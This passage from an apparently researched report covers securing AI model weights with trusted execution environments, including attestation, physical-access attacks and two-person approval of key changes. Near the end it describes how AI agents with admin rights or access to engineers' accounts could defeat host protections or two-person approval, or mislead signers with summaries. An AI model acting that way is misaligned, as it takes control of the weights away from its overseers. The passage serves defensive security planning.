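TEEs also slow a model down, mostly because the processor and GPU have to encrypt the data they exchange. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024), a benchmark of the chip generation that includes the H100, found an overhead below 7 per cent for most typical language model queries and close to zero for larger models and longer texts.

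Those results are encouraging for a model as large as Kimi K3, but its weights alone would fill about 20 H100s, which usually have 80 gigabytes of memory each. A company serving the model would also have to protect the traffic between GPUs, which could increase the overhead. Even at 7 per cent, a company that spends $1 billion a year on serving its models would need up to $75 million more to handle the same number of requests.

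### Attacks that need physical access

Since October 2025, researchers have published several attacks on TEEs that require physical access to the server.

| Attack | Access required | What it undermined |
|---|---|---|
| WireTap (October 2025) | Physical access | Intel SGX on an older generation of servers |
| Battering RAM (October 2025) | Limited physical access | Protected memory on Intel and AMD servers, and attestation |
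| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Physical access | Secret keys in Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP; NVIDIA's GPU attestation |
| DDRop (September 2026) | Control of the server's software and brief physical access | Intel TDX, Intel Scalable SGX and AMD SEV-SNP |

The Hacker News (2025) describes the likely users of Battering RAM as a dishonest cloud provider or an insider with limited physical access. TEE.fail is more worrying for key release because, as SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* reports, it works on current servers and can extract the keys that sign attestation. With such a key, an attacker could run AI software without TEE protection and still produce evidence that looks genuine. Pogorelec notes the same limit in WCM, where a valid signature looks identical whether it came from the chip or from someone who stole the key.

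*New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that researchers used DDRop to overwrite the measurement a TDX virtual machine uses to prove it started in a trusted state, so a machine under an attacker's control could pass the check. They also read a victim's protected memory, but showed this only in TDX's default mode.

Intel, AMD and Arm responded to Battering RAM, one of the 2025 attacks, by saying that their products are not designed to resist physical attacks. Intel (2025) wrote that TEE.fail did not change this position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigations, and AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* gives the same answer to a report of an attack that needs access to the motherboard. Kovacs reports that Intel also responded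 to Battering RAM by urging customers to protect their machines physically and saying that a memory encryption feature on some of its processors can help. The researchers confirmed that no software or firmware update could fix the problem.

AMD has made at least one exception. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes another attack that requires physical access and falls outside the company's stated limits. AMD still released mitigations in December 2025 as an additional layer of defence.

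These attacks are a smaller worry in a developer's own guarded data centre than in WCM's main use, where the customer owns the building and can spend as long as it likes with the machine. The chip makers' position therefore leaves a serious gap there, and a developer that sends its best weights to a customer still relies partly on the contract to protect them.

Physical security does not stop every attack. Tom's Hardware reports that Fabricked, an attack on AMD SEV-SNP, requires control of the host machine but no physical access. A capable agent with administrator rights on the host could have that control, so a company should avoid giving agents those rights, even on servers with TEEs.

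### Which machine is answering

Attestation shows that approved software is running on a genuine chip, but it may not show which chip or where. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) covers research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, which combines attestation with an encrypted internet connection. A client could check a legitimate server but then encrypt its data to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation evidence to the connection, and none prevented this. The affected systems include one that Meta uses for WhatsApp.

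For weights, the data at risk is the key that decrypts the model. WCM tries to avoid the problem by encrypting that key to the temporary public key in the evidence, so a machine that passes on another machine's attestation should be unable to read it. The design is sensible, but Siddique's software example did not test it, and the failure of seven other methods is a reason to test it independently.

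A developer that uses key release only in its own data centres can add a simpler check by recording the identity of every chip when it installs the server and refusing keys to all others. An attestation key stolen from a machine elsewhere would then be useless, and an attacker would have to compromise one of the developer's own servers.

### Approved software and dishonest users

Even if the hardware works perfectly, the approved software has the decrypted weights. Attestation identifies this software but doesn't show that it is safe. Siddique points out that an application with an approved export function still has that function after it is attested.

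Somebody therefore has to read the code, which is much easier for a small program that only answers questions than for a full research system. Cohere plans to publish all the software that Model Vault uses to serve its models, so that independent auditors can check that it does not log, export or leak data. Kerner describes this as a protection for customers' data, but an auditor could also look for ways to export weights.

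The measurement describes the software as it started. Even if the code was reviewed before launch, an attacker who later exploits a flaw may be able to change what the software does without changing the measurement. When the developer fixes a known flaw, it also has to remove the old version from the approved list, or the key server will keep releasing keys to that version.

Attestation also doesn't show whether the person or agent using the software is honest, so an intruder with an employee's password gets the same answers as the employee. If the program only returns text, the intruder can get only what the model will write, and a limit on outbound data can cap the total. But if the approved software includes a console where researchers can run any code, the measurement stays the same whatever they type, and anyone at the console again has access to readable weights.

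A company could approve separate programs for tasks that need the weights themselves, such as training, debugging and converting formats. The conversion program could read and write only encrypted weights, so an agent could request a conversion without seeing the unencrypted weights. WCM's test suite includes cases on derived models, which suggests that OPAQUE expects such uses. Debugging is much harder to confine because its purpose is to let a person look inside the model. The company could restrict it to a few people, as RAND's limits on direct access would require.

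Every new version of an approved program has a new measurement, so a company that updates five such programs weekly has to change the policy 260 times a year. This is manageable, but an administrator who tires of it might approve a whole series of future versions in advance, which would mean trusting whoever can add a version to the series.

### Two people for every change of key or policy

If a single engineer can add measurements to the approved list, that engineer can write a program that exports the weights and add its measurement to the list. The chip will measure the program accurately, and the key server will find the measurement on the list and release the key. As with metadata, the holder of the weights writes the evidence that the control relies on, in this case the approved list.

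Two-person approval closes this route by requiring two people to sign a change before the key server accepts it. WCM's manifest is similar, since both the builder and the custodian sign it. They will often be different organisations with different interests, which makes collusion less likely than between two colleagues. Within one company, the two signers could come from separate teams, such as the one that writes the serving software and the one that runs the key server.

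The two-person rule must also cover exporting the key, restoring it from a backup, changing who may approve and resetting an approver's login, because each can have the same result as changing the list of measurements. An administrator who can add an approver account without a second person can supply both signatures. An emergency procedure that lets one person act at night has the same weakness, so it should also require two people.

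Requiring exactly two named people is fragile, because one illness can stop a necessary security fix. Most companies would therefore authorise a larger group and accept any two of its members. A group of *n* people contains

*n*(*n* − 1) / 2

possible pairs. Five approvers make 10 pairs, and 20 make 190. Each additional pair is another chance of collusion, or of one thief getting into two accounts, so the group should be only as large as the work requires.

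The second person also has to verify the request, because colleagues who scan one another's badges, as Linwei Ding's intern did for him, may approve a policy change just as readily. The reviewer can rebuild the program from the reviewed source code and compare the resulting measurement with the one in the request. This works only if the same code always produces the same file. OPAQUE says two independent builds of its software kit gave identical output across 5,948 files, so the requirement is realistic, at least for software of that kind.

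AI agents make the two-person rule easier to defeat by accident. If two engineers let agents act through their accounts, one agent could request a change and the other approve it without either engineer reading it. A company can prevent this by keeping each signing key in a hardware device that a person has to touch to sign. The engineers may still rely on an agent's summary of the change, and if both read the same misleading summary, the second signature adds very little protection.
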